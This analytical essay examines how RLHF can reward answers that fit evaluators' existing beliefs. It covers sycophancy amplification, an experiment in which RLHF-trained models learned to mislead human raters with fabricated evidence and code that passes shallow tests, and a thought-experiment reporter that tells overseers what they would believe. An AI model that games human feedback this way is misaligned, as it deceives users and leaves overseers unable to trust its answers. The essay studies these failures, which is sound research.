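# Exploiting evaluators' existing beliefs versus changing them

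## Human ratings as a training signal, and the argument from small persuasion effects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, after a first stage of training in which the model learns to continue text. Evaluators compare answers, the developer turns their comparisons into a numerical score, and further training pushes the model toward answers that score well. Some evaluators are users who pick the better of two replies in a chat window, and others are raters hired by a company.

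Training on human ratings works when answers score well because they are good. Answers can also score well for reasons that have little to do with quality, two of which involve the evaluator's beliefs. An answer may change those beliefs, so that the evaluator approves of something they would earlier have marked down, or it may fit the beliefs they already hold. Researchers have run many experiments on how far AI systems change people's minds, and several commentators find the results reassuring. Whether the results are also reassuring about human ratings depends on how much harm an answer can do by fitting a belief without changing it.

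### How comparisons become a reward

The raw material is usually a choice between two answers to the same question. A company cannot ask a person about every answer its model might give, so it trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard mathematics. The reward model assigns each answer a number, r, and only the differences between these numbers matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

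P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two rewards are equal, the chance that an evaluator prefers A is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. Training searches for the rewards that make the evaluators' actual choices most probable. If three in four evaluators prefer A, the best-fitting rewards put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. This lead depends on the share of evaluators who preferred A, not on whether they were right.

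The developer then trains the language model against the reward model. Shapira and colleagues write the usual goal as a balance between two things, a high expected reward and a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. (The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.) A parameter β sets the exchange rate. A larger β makes the penalty cheaper, so training pushes the model harder toward reward, and this push is what people in the field call optimization pressure. In the idealized case the balance has an exact solution, where the sign ∝ means "in proportion to":

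new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β·r)

If the model at first gave the same two answers equally often, training with β = 1 makes it give A three times as often as B, matching the vote. With β = 3, the ratio is 27 to 1. The model then almost always gives A, even though evaluators favoured it only three to one and nobody's opinion of A has risen.

Developers can also apply the pressure without retraining the model, by using best-of-N selection. The model generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. N sets the strength of the pressure, as β does in training.

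### Why "rated highly" comes apart from "good"

Human ratings are a proxy for quality, meaning that they stand in for something harder to measure. For ordinary answers they may be an excellent proxy, since most people prefer a recipe that works to one that doesn't. But optimization favours whatever raises the score, so the answers at the very top of the ranking include some that are excellent and some that evaluators overrate.

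Suppose one draft in twenty contains an error that evaluators happen to like, such as an uncertain figure stated with confidence, and these drafts always outscore the rest. A model that gives its first draft makes the error 5% of the time. With best-of-16 selection the rate rises to 56%, and with best-of-64 it reaches 96%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, and its rankings may match those of evaluators on nearly every ordinary pair of answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under both methods, optimization makes a trait more common when answers with that trait are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. The theorem applies equally to good traits, so it also explains the cases where RLHF works.

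The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the answers that the optimized model now gives. Evaluators who notice the confident wrong figures will mark them down, and the developer will retrain the reward model on these judgements. On this hopeful view, new errors may keep appearing in the reward model, but human judgement will keep correcting them.

Collecting more comparisons helps when a reward model has seen too few to predict what people prefer, but not when people themselves prefer the worse answer. Shapira and colleagues contrast this second case with tasks that a machine can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. If the reward favours bad answers on those tasks, somebody has specified the test badly. A reward model trained on preferences is supposed to reproduce what people prefer, so a systematic bias in its scores reflects a bias in the feedback. More ratings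 from the same evaluators would only measure that bias more precisely.

So training can end up optimizing for the feedback itself. A model rewarded for pleasing evaluators will learn to produce whatever pleases them, including mistakes, and the next round of ratings will be higher.

### The argument from small persuasion effects

How much this matters would seem to depend on how easily an optimizer, meaning the training process or the system that it produces, can corrupt the judgement of the people who do the rating. Research on persuasion appears to offer a reassuring answer. Set out in steps, it runs:

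1. Human feedback fails to correct an AI system only so far as evaluators' judgement is corrupt.
2. To corrupt their judgement, an optimizer must change what they believe or want.
3. The changes that researchers have measured are small, or they fade.
4. So the corruption of human feedback is limited.

This argument is a reconstruction. The writers who come closest to it write about elections and misinformation, and they supply premise 3 and a conclusion about AI's influence on the general public.

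Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. One reason they give is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Supply already exceeds demand, so an AI system that produces more would make little difference. They also expect political advertising to keep having small effects, whether or not campaigns tailor it to its targets, "because persuasion is difficult".

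Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, extended the case after the 2024 elections. They cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, which put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. Another campaign they cite showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. They also note that couples tend to share their politics mostly because people choose partners who agree with them, with little evidence that partners change each other's views. If people don't adopt the politics of someone they live with, Simon and Altay see little reason to expect much more from a chatbot.

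Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, came to a similar view from two large experiments in which chatbots argued about politics with voters. The chatbots shifted people's stated positions, mainly by offering facts and arguments. But the shifts were modest and might not last or lead to action, and whatever first led a person to a belief is likely to reassert itself after the conversation. Stafford was reassured about the wider effect of such systems on public debate.

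*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint, is one recent challenge to premise 3. AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, though they leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. The result doesn't refute the premise by itself, because AI could out-persuade humans and still move people only a little.

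Some of the reasons for expecting small effects are also weaker for raters. Simon and Altay call attention the main bottleneck, because a message that nobody sees has no effect, but evaluators read the answers as part of their job. They also caution that researchers paid the participants in AI persuasion experiments, and that people might not engage with a chatbot in the same way unpaid. This limits how well the experiments predict elections, but it matters much less for predicting how hired raters behave, since companies pay them too.

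Premise 2 is weaker, and none of this addresses it. A reader can accept that persuasion effects are tiny and vanish within a week and still reject the conclusion.

### A manager whose mind never changes

Suppose a sales manager has been certain for ten years that his company loses customers over price. When he judges his analysts' monthly reports, he finds the ones that blame price sharp, but the ones that blame slow deliveries seem thin to him and he sends them back for more evidence. The analysts who write about price get promoted and newcomers copy them. After a few years almost every report blames price, without anyone having to plan it.

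A researcher who surveyed the manager at the beginning and at the end would find no change in his attitude. Yet his approval no longer shows whether a report is right, and the deliveries are still late. He may be correct about price in some years, but his approval would look the same in the years when he is wrong.

The objection to premise 2 is that evaluators can be in the manager's position. Their ratings can reward wrong answers because of what they already believe, and an optimizer can exploit those beliefs without changing them. The manager's staff know his opinions, and a language model can often infer an evaluator's from the question. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" Where many evaluators share a belief, a reward model can learn the pattern from their comparisons even if none of them states the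 belief.

The argument works only if "corrupt" changes meaning between its two premises. A defender might reply that nobody corrupted the manager, because he was biased before the staff arrived and they only adapted to his bias. It is fair to use "corrupt" only for judgement that someone has altered, but then premise 1 is false, because feedback can fail without any corruption. If the word instead describes any judgement that fails to tell good work from bad, premise 1 survives but premise 2 is false.

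The better reply is that evaluators' existing bias may be slight, and a slight bias might do little harm. Persuasion experiments are poorly suited to settling this empirical question, because the relevant quantity is how much higher people rate an answer that agrees with them than an equally accurate one that doesn't. Optimization can also amplify a modest preference among evaluators in the system they train, as in the earlier example, where a vote of three to one became a ratio of 27 to 1.

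The sceptics' own evidence fits the objection rather well. Simon and Altay hold that mass persuasion mostly fails when it runs against people's existing incentives, preferences or values, and that misinformation finds an audience when it supports the right narrative. They suggest that AI systems will probably try to match their users' views, which might reinforce those views. They regard this as a possible problem but one already common in social life, and they add that most people still meet opposing opinions elsewhere. That is some reassurance about what citizens will end up believing. It is little help to a developer, who has only the ratings, because raters gave the higher rating to the answer that matched their views. If old beliefs reassert themselves, as Stafford argues, every later round of training can exploit them again.

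Simon and Altay explain resistance to persuasion by what Mercier calls open vigilance: people check whether a message is compatible with what they already believe, whether good arguments support it, and whether the source is reliable and well-meaning. Of these checks, a message that agrees with the reader passes the first most easily. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, a theoretical paper on science education, Kubsch (2026) argues that such vigilance keeps readers from giving a source too much weight against their own beliefs, while a different habit, actively open-minded thinking, keeps them from giving their own beliefs too much weight. On Kubsch's account, a reader who accepts a false claim because nothing they know counts against it has still judged properly by the evidence they hold. For the reasons Simon and Altay give, an evaluator can therefore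 be very hard to persuade and still prefer a false answer that agrees with what they already believe.

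## Changing, exploiting and strengthening a belief

The sales manager's analysts won his approval without changing his opinion, but many answers both exploit a belief and change it. When a chatbot praises a user's business plan, the praise fits the hopes the user already had, and it may also make them slightly more confident that the plan will work. We can see how much each effect contributes to the rating by comparing it with the rating an honest reply would have received and the rating the same praise would have received if the user's belief had not changed.

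### Splitting the gain

Let R(y, s) be the rating that an evaluator in state s gives to an output y. The state is whatever the evaluator brings to the task, meaning their beliefs, tastes and standards. Let h be an honest output, and let y be the output that the optimizer chose instead. Reading y may move the evaluator from s to a new state, s′. The gain from choosing y is R(y, s′) − R(h, s), and adding and subtracting R(y, s) splits it:

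R(y, s′) − R(h, s) = [R(y, s) − R(h, s)] + [R(y, s′) − R(y, s)]

The first bracket, the exploitation term, is y's lead over h if the evaluator's beliefs stay the same. The second, the change term, is the extra rating y gets by changing those beliefs.

Suppose the business plan has a serious hole in its budget. The user would give 6.0 out of 10 to an honest reply that points this out, and 7.5 to a flattering one if their beliefs did not change. But the flattering reply makes them a little more confident in the plan, so they give it 7.7. The flattering reply therefore scores 1.7 points more than the honest one, with 1.5 points coming from exploiting the user's existing beliefs and 0.2 from changing them.

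Suppose researchers prove that no reply can gain more than 0.2 points by changing this user's mind. Their proof would bound the change term but leave the exploitation term unchanged. A training process that never shifted the user's beliefs would still favour the flattering reply by 1.5 points.

An evaluator who sees both replies side by side judges them in the same state, so a shift in that state helps the flattering reply only if it raises that reply's rating more than the honest one's. Praise that only improves the user's mood, adding 0.2 to both ratings, doesn't help the flattering reply win more comparisons. If the shift adds 0.2 to the flattering reply's rating alone, and the ratings serve as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, that reply's win rate rises from 82% to 85%.

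The formula assumes that the honest reply doesn't change the evaluator's belief, but sometimes it will. If the reply convinces the user that there is a hole in the budget, and the user rates it 6.8 for finding the hole, the gain from flattery falls from 1.7 to 0.9. Persuasion can favour honest replies too. If people are hard to persuade, honest replies will benefit in this way less often.

The exploitation term is also too broad, because it counts every advantage that y has at a fixed state, including clear prose and a tidy layout, which exploit no belief. Comparing evaluators who hold a belief with evaluators who don't can isolate the part that depends on the belief. If the flattering reply leads by 1.5 among people who are proud of their plans and by 0.3 among people with no stake in them, pride accounts for 1.2 of the lead. When the two outputs are equally accurate and differ only in whether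 they agree with the evaluator, the lead that results from agreement is the agreement premium.

Shapira and colleagues define a measure for reward models that is closely related to the exploitation term. For questions that signal a false belief, it is the average reward of answers that endorse the belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. They hold people's preferences fixed throughout, so the amplification they describe needs no change term.

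### What an answer can change

"Change" in the formula could refer to any part of the evaluator's state, and these parts behave differently. A standing attitude is a lasting view for or against something, such as the manager's conviction about prices. It can affect the ratings of every answer on the subject, and a survey can measure it before and after.

An answer can also change the evaluator's belief about whether that answer is right. Someone who has never thought about how Dutch polders are drained can come to believe within a minute that a wrong explanation is correct. They had no prior attitude on the subject to change, and they may forget the explanation within hours, but their rating will already be in the training data.

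Finally, an answer can change the evaluator's standard for judging answers. A rater who has read hundreds of replies that open with a confident summary may begin to treat a reply without one as careless. This would affect how they mark replies to any question, even if their opinions on every topic stayed the same.

Evidence about one of these parts is weak evidence about the others. The argument from small persuasion effects relies on election studies, which concern political attitudes and votes rather than verdicts on single answers or standards of judgement.

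### Strengthening

The user with the business plan was hopeful before the flattering reply and more confident after it. People wouldn't ordinarily say that the reply changed the user's mind. But exploiting a belief, by definition, leaves it unchanged, and this user's belief did change. The distinction between changing and exploiting beliefs doesn't fit well when an evaluator becomes more certain or more extreme in a view they already held.

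In the formula, strengthening a belief falls under the change term, because s′ differs from s, but it has little in common with conversion. To convert people, a system usually has to tell them something they don't want to hear, which is likely to lower its rating. Strengthening doesn't require this, since the same sentence can please users and make them surer of what they believe. An optimizer that searches only for answers that fit existing beliefs may therefore strengthen them as a by-product. Experiments that measure approval and belief together could test whether agreeable chatbots do this in practice.

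Strengthening can also enlarge the exploitation term the next time round. Before the conversation, the flattering reply led the honest one by 7.5 to 6.0. A user who is now surer of the plan might give the next flattering reply 7.7 and the next honest one only 5.8, so the lead grows from 1.5 to 1.9 while the user's opinion stays on the same side. (Whether training rewards a system for gains that arrive in later conversations is a separate question.)

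Averages can hide the effect entirely. On a seven-point attitude scale, half a group might start at 2 and half at 6. If a chatbot that agrees with everyone moves the first half to 1.5 and the second half to 6.5, the average stays at 4 even though every person has moved.

*Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019), a review of research on political persuasion, cites evidence that hearing the other side's moral rhetoric can also make people more committed to their own stance. A claim that immigrants pollute society, for instance, may harden liberals' support for immigration. This route would do little to raise an optimizer's ratings, because people are unlikely to reward an answer that offends them. A message can also change how someone holds a view. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (Kodapanakkal and colleagues) found that moral arguments can turn an opinion into a matter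 of right and wrong. A survey that asked only which side people were on would not detect this.

### Arguments that start from what people already accept

The contrast between exploiting and changing beliefs is harder to apply when an argument changes one belief by exploiting another, as persuasion normally does. Aristotle built much of his account of rhetoric around the enthymeme, an argument that takes its premises from what the audience already believes and often leaves one unspoken because listeners will supply it. Feinberg and Willer begin their review with similar advice from Pascal, who told persuaders to consider which principles a person accepts and then look for a link between those principles and the matter at hand.

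Moral reframing, which Feinberg and Willer review, applies this advice to politics. The persuader argues for a position using the values of its usual opponents. An appeal for same-sex marriage is likely to win more support from conservatives if it describes gay Americans as proud and patriotic than if it demands equal rights. In one experiment, liberals supported military spending more after reading that the military helps overcome income inequality and racial discrimination than after reading about patriotism and American dominance. Stanford News (2015) reports that the original studies found the same pattern for national health insurance and for making English the official language of the United States. In a later field experiment that the review cites, canvassers made effective pro-choice appeals by framing them around a moral value the resident had voiced early in the conversation.

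The liberal readers' commitment to fairness didn't change, but they came to see the military as serving fairness, and their view of military spending changed accordingly. Feinberg and Willer attribute the effect to this perceived match. They argue that people find it hard to discount an argument that appeals to their deepest convictions, even when it supports a position they would normally oppose. The argument therefore exploits one belief and changes another. The distinction between exploiting and changing works well for each belief separately, but it doesn't clearly classify the argument as a whole.

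Appealing to an evaluator's existing beliefs can also raise ratings. Suppose a liberal reader rates the quality of the two essays on military spending. Part of the fairness essay's lead would remain even if the reader still opposed the spending as much as before, because the essay is about something they care about. The rest comes from persuading them. The first part alone would raise the score of a system trained on ratings, though a political advocate would still have failed to change the reader's mind.

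The evidence that reframing changes minds is mixed. Feinberg and Willer list several studies with inconsistent results. *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, found no evidence that matching a climate message to people's moral values increased their support for climate policy. Participants did not judge the matched messages more effective either, but they did judge a message less effective when its moral frame clashed with their values. Perceived effectiveness is closer to a quality rating than policy support is, though it is not quite the same thing.

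### False beliefs that would otherwise have gone

Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds, and asks a chatbot how soon some leftover antibiotics will make them feel better. The chatbot replies that they should notice an improvement within two days. The user's false belief is the same before and after the reply, so the change term is zero, even though a correction might well have ended the belief.

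The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan included such cases in their 1977 classification of deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, they call it positive deception when the victim acquires a false belief or continues to hold one, and negative deception when the victim loses a true belief or fails to gain one. The deceiver can either cause each of these four results (commission) or allow it (omission), which gives eight kinds of deception.

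The chatbot's reply helps a false belief continue, so under this scheme it is positive deception by commission. The test is whether the person would have given up the belief "but for the act" or, in a weaker version, would have been more likely to give it up. If the chatbot had explained when to take the pills without mentioning the mistake, it would have deceived by omission.

Chisholm and Feehan also allowed for unintentional deception, which matters here because a training process need not intend anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers instead reserve "deceive" for intentional acts and use "mislead" for the wider class, but the choice of word doesn't affect the rating.

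The contrast between exploiting a belief and changing it is difficult to draw because it depends on the choice of comparison. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) translates Chisholm and Feehan's scheme into formal logic and treats deception as a form of reasoning about causes. A claim about causes needs an account of what would otherwise have happened. If a hundred users believe that antibiotics cure colds, and all of them would keep the belief whether a chatbot confirmed it or said nothing, an experiment comparing confirmation with silence would measure no effect. But if an honest answer would have led thirty of them to drop the belief, then thirty people hold a false belief because the chatbot confirmed it.

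The reply exploits an existing belief and changes nothing over time, but it makes a large difference to what people believe compared with the honest reply. The formula's change term measures change over time, so the formula classifies this case as exploitation. That is right for explaining why the reply scored well, but the size of the change term then doesn't show how many people the reply kept in error.

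### Raters convinced that a wrong answer is right

In the examples so far, the evaluator already had a relevant belief or value. Hired raters often have neither, because they are checking an answer to a question they have never seen before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a model can make such raters accept wrong answers. The experiment is dated because its two models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, but it clearly shows what kind of belief can change during rating.

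One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers tested each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the reading task they hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, so they had good reason not to be generous.

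Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share of correct outputs. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of this kind of argument and one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. The acceptance figures below cover only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training.

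| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with better-chosen quotations, more convincing fabrications and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and, even when wrong, often passed every test the evaluators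 thought of.

The evaluators came to believe that the answer in front of them was right, which is a changed belief in the usual sense. These outputs did not need to flatter anyone or confirm an opinion to have that effect. The evaluators probably had no long-standing views about the passages for an attitude survey to measure.

But the training also exploited a testing habit that stayed the same. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. To imitate this habit, they rewarded the programming model whenever its code passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. Training then produced programs that were good at passing simple tests, so the evaluators missed the errors when they checked in their usual way.

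The formula does not determine which description is correct. Attitudes and standards exist before the evaluator reads y, so we can ask how the evaluator would have rated y if they had not changed. A belief about whether y is right has no earlier value to hold fixed. If we treat this verdict as a step in the evaluator's method of rating, the whole gain counts as exploitation of the method. If we treat it as a new belief, much of the gain counts as change. The total gain is the same either way, but anyone who claims that AI systems can hardly change people's beliefs needs to say whether the claim includes verdicts of this kind. Here the acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 18 to 24 points, and this did not require any change in existing attitudes.

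The study's design partly explains the size of the effect. The time limits were tight, and the programming reward copied a shortcut that the researchers already knew evaluators took. But in the control condition, where the researchers trained the models on actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Most of the harm from optimization occurred where the reward missed the same errors as the evaluators.

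### Reporting what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to describe an extreme case of this. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. The system considers many possible plans, a prediction model works out what a camera in the vault would show after each one, and people judge the plans by the predicted pictures. A plan that protects the diamond looks good to them, but so does one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false image.

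The prediction model must somehow represent the tampering to predict the false image. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple cases where people know the right answer, and hope it will answer honestly in the hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the simple cases. The direct translator puts the prediction model's inferences about the vault into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Christiano and colleagues describe these answers as what the person should believe and what the person would believe, respectively. The reporters give different answers only when a plan is good enough to fool people, in which case the translator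 answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

The two give identical answers on the simple cases, so training cannot distinguish them there. If the people who label those cases make a mistake, training will favour the simulator, which reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues think it is unclear which of the two training would produce, and they consider that uncertainty reason enough to worry.

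The human simulator comes close to pure exploitation. It gives evaluators the conclusion they would have reached themselves, so it does not have to change their minds, and an evaluator who relies on the video will mark its answer correct. In *ELK prize results*, a later account of proposed solutions, the Alignment Research Center notes that such a reporter "performs inference in the human's model", which suggests that it contains a description of how people reason. One proposal was to detect simulators by looking for computations that resemble those of a model known to predict human behaviour.

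Strictly speaking, though, the simulator exploits how evaluators draw conclusions from pictures, rather than an existing belief. Before they watch the video, the evaluators have no belief about where the diamond will be afterwards. The simulator predicts what they will conclude from the video, much as the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment suited the tests that evaluators were going to write.

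The case is harder to classify when the reporter and the guarding system are treated as one system. If the guarding system chooses a plan that tampers with the camera, it gives people a false belief about the vault, which the reporter then confirms. An observer who starts measuring people's beliefs when the reporter answers will find no change, but one who starts before the tampering will find that the combined system created the belief it later exploited.

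## What persuasion experiments measure

Most of the evidence on how far AI systems can change minds comes from experiments in which researchers ask people for their views just before a conversation and again just after it.

### The standard design

A participant reads a policy statement, for instance that the voting age should fall to 16, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100, often by answering three similar questions that the researchers average. A computer then assigns the participant at random to a persuader who argues for the statement or to a control group, whose members may chat with an AI system about something neutral. After a conversation of up to ten exchanges, everyone answers the same questions again. The researchers then fit an equation of roughly this form:

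final rating = a + b × first rating + τ × T + error

T is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group, so τ is the persuasion effect. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuader's group finishes at 63 and the control group at 51, the effect is 12 points. People rarely answer a question exactly the same way twice, and the control group shows how far their answers would have drifted without the persuader. Including the first rating makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from differences in first ratings.

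### How large the effects are

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), ran the largest experiments of this kind. About 42,000 people in the UK took part nearly 77,000 times in total, each time talking to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political statements. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, or 27% more. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

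The researchers also optimized some models for persuasion. They trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's attitude, generated at least 12 replies at every turn, and showed the participant the one with the largest predicted shift. This is best-of-N selection with attitude change instead of approval as the reward. It added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for open-source models, but only 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8 for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. The largest gain from any such training was 51%. The open-source models also became slightly less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method underestimates what this kind of training could achieve, because they used the reward model only to select among replies that a model had written under the same instructions.

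*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used the same design to compare AI with human persuaders, who ranged from crowd workers to world-champion debaters. Its latest version adds a follow-up from September 2026, in which 2,782 participants rated the statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. In the conversations followed up, AI had initially moved people by 12.9 points and human persuaders by 7.3. Months later, AI's effect was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up (publicly committed to its analysis in advance), but they analysed it in the same way as the original results.

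An immediate effect of 12.9 points is hard to call small. Of the participants who initially opposed the statement and talked to AI, 48% ended up supporting it. Several other experiments have found smaller effects. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 moved Americans by 2.5 to 4 points on immigration and school teaching. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved American voters by about 2 to 4 points towards the presidential candidate they opposed, and Canadian and Polish voters by about 10.

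*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) adapted the 2025 British design and found another large shift, of 12.6 points. However, the study used 60 issues on which people had already proved persuadable, and it had no neutral conversation as a control. On this evidence, "small" now describes the lasting effect better than the immediate one.

Premise 3 of the argument from small persuasion effects, that the changes are small or fade, therefore holds mainly because they fade. Fading helps protect an evaluator's judgement in later months, but it does much less to protect a rating the evaluator enters at the end of the conversation, when the effect is near its largest.

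### Moving people towards an assigned stance

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which conclusion the persuader had to argue for. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against each participant's existing view every time. In the British experiments, the chatbot had to defend a statement chosen beforehand, whether or not the participant already agreed with it. The sales manager's analysts, by contrast, could choose to blame price. A system trained on ratings can likewise take whichever side earns the higher rating.

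The American election experiment shows what happens to the persuasion effect when a chatbot takes the participant's side. As Science News reports, chatbots that supported the candidate a person already preferred had little effect on that person's views. By the standards of persuasion research these chatbots had failed, partly perhaps because committed supporters have little room to move up the scale. Whether people would have rated them highly is a separate matter, and the persuasion effect contains no information about it. (In terms of the earlier formula, it describes the move from s to s′ without putting a rating on either bracket.)

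Some researchers do collect ratings of the speaker alongside attitudes, and the two sometimes rise or fall together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports an experiment that limited one group of AI persuaders to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The persuasion effect fell by 4.2 points, and participants' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each on 100-point scales. Their enjoyment fell by about 6 points.

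Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot the same and varied what participants knew about it. Participants who saw only a label saying the content was AI-generated shifted their attitudes by 13.1 points. Those who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal, shifted by 6.3 points and rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale.

In other cases, attitudes change without a clear change in approval. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot designed to shift people's moral judgements with a control chatbot. The first chatbot changed participants' values, but participants did not rate it as significantly more or less likeable or convincing than the control. The comparison included 53 people, so it could have missed a modest difference.

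An optimizer that exploits existing beliefs would produce the reverse pattern, raising ratings without changing attitudes. None of these comparisons tests for that pattern or estimates the agreement premium, because the researchers varied the persuader's speed, instructions or purpose and recorded ratings only as a secondary outcome.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports, as a secondary result, that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. If evaluators give high ratings to answers that make them feel informed, their ratings will do little to discourage such false claims.

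### Why knowing a person's views adds little to persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether chatbots persuade people more easily when they know those people's existing beliefs. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In other versions they also supplied facts such as age, ideology and party, and used this information to train the model or to select its replies. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%, and no version added more than one point.

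Argyle and colleagues also found that messages GPT-4 tailored to a participant's traits and beliefs did about as well as generic ones, in a design that could reliably detect differences of around two points. They note that other researchers have reported significant benefits from tailoring, so the question is still open, but the very large British sample makes a big general effect unlikely.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer the explanation that personalization helps only when people respond differently to the same message. Earlier experiments suggest that new information moves most people in the same direction by similar amounts, largely regardless of their initial views. If a good argument for a policy moves supporters and opponents about equally, knowing which of them it is talking to does little to help a chatbot change their views.

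A textbook that Argyle and colleagues cite gives the traditional advice that "the persuader moves the message to the receiver". The chatbot in these experiments could follow this advice only in part, because it could change its examples and the values it appealed to but not the conclusion it argued for. A system that seeks approval can also change the conclusion.

Information about people's existing views can raise a chatbot's ratings considerably, even if the chatbot changes no one's mind. Suppose that people rate an answer 8 out of 10 when it takes their side on a tax and 5 when it takes the other side, and that the population is evenly divided. Without information about people's views, a chatbot will average 6.5 whichever side it takes. With that information, it can score 8 every time, a gain of 1.5 points. Personalization helps when people respond to the same answer in opposite ways,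 as they do here.

The figures of 8 and 5 are invented, and the real gap might be much narrower. We can't estimate the gap from the personalization results, because the chatbot could not choose which side to argue. The results would look the same whether people strongly preferred answers that agreed with them or had no preference.

### Petitions and donations

Giving a rating is an action, and people's actions don't always follow their attitudes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments that measured both, with 14,779 people in the UK. A chatbot tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition, child poverty or the protection of trees. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization behind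 the petition.

The conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment could also donate part of a bonus payment to the organization, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot donated an extra 4.9% of the bonus. Attitudes also changed, but in the second experiment support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

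The researchers then compared the versions of the chatbot and found almost no correlation between a version's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, either across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (r = 0.05) or across the eight persuasion strategies of the second (r = 0.18). If attitudes drove signing, the versions that changed attitudes most should also have collected the most signatures. With so few conditions, however, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation.

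The results for individual strategies are further evidence that changing people's attitudes is separate from getting them to sign. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it increased signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the chatbot combine all the techniques increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Conditions in which people reported learning more also changed attitudes more (r = 0.87 in the first experiment), but did not produce more signatures.

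In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who had. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes changed less because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this was not the reason. They describe the increase in signing as mobilization, which means getting people to act on a view they already hold. Measuring only attitudes would have missed much of the chatbot's effect on these supporters.

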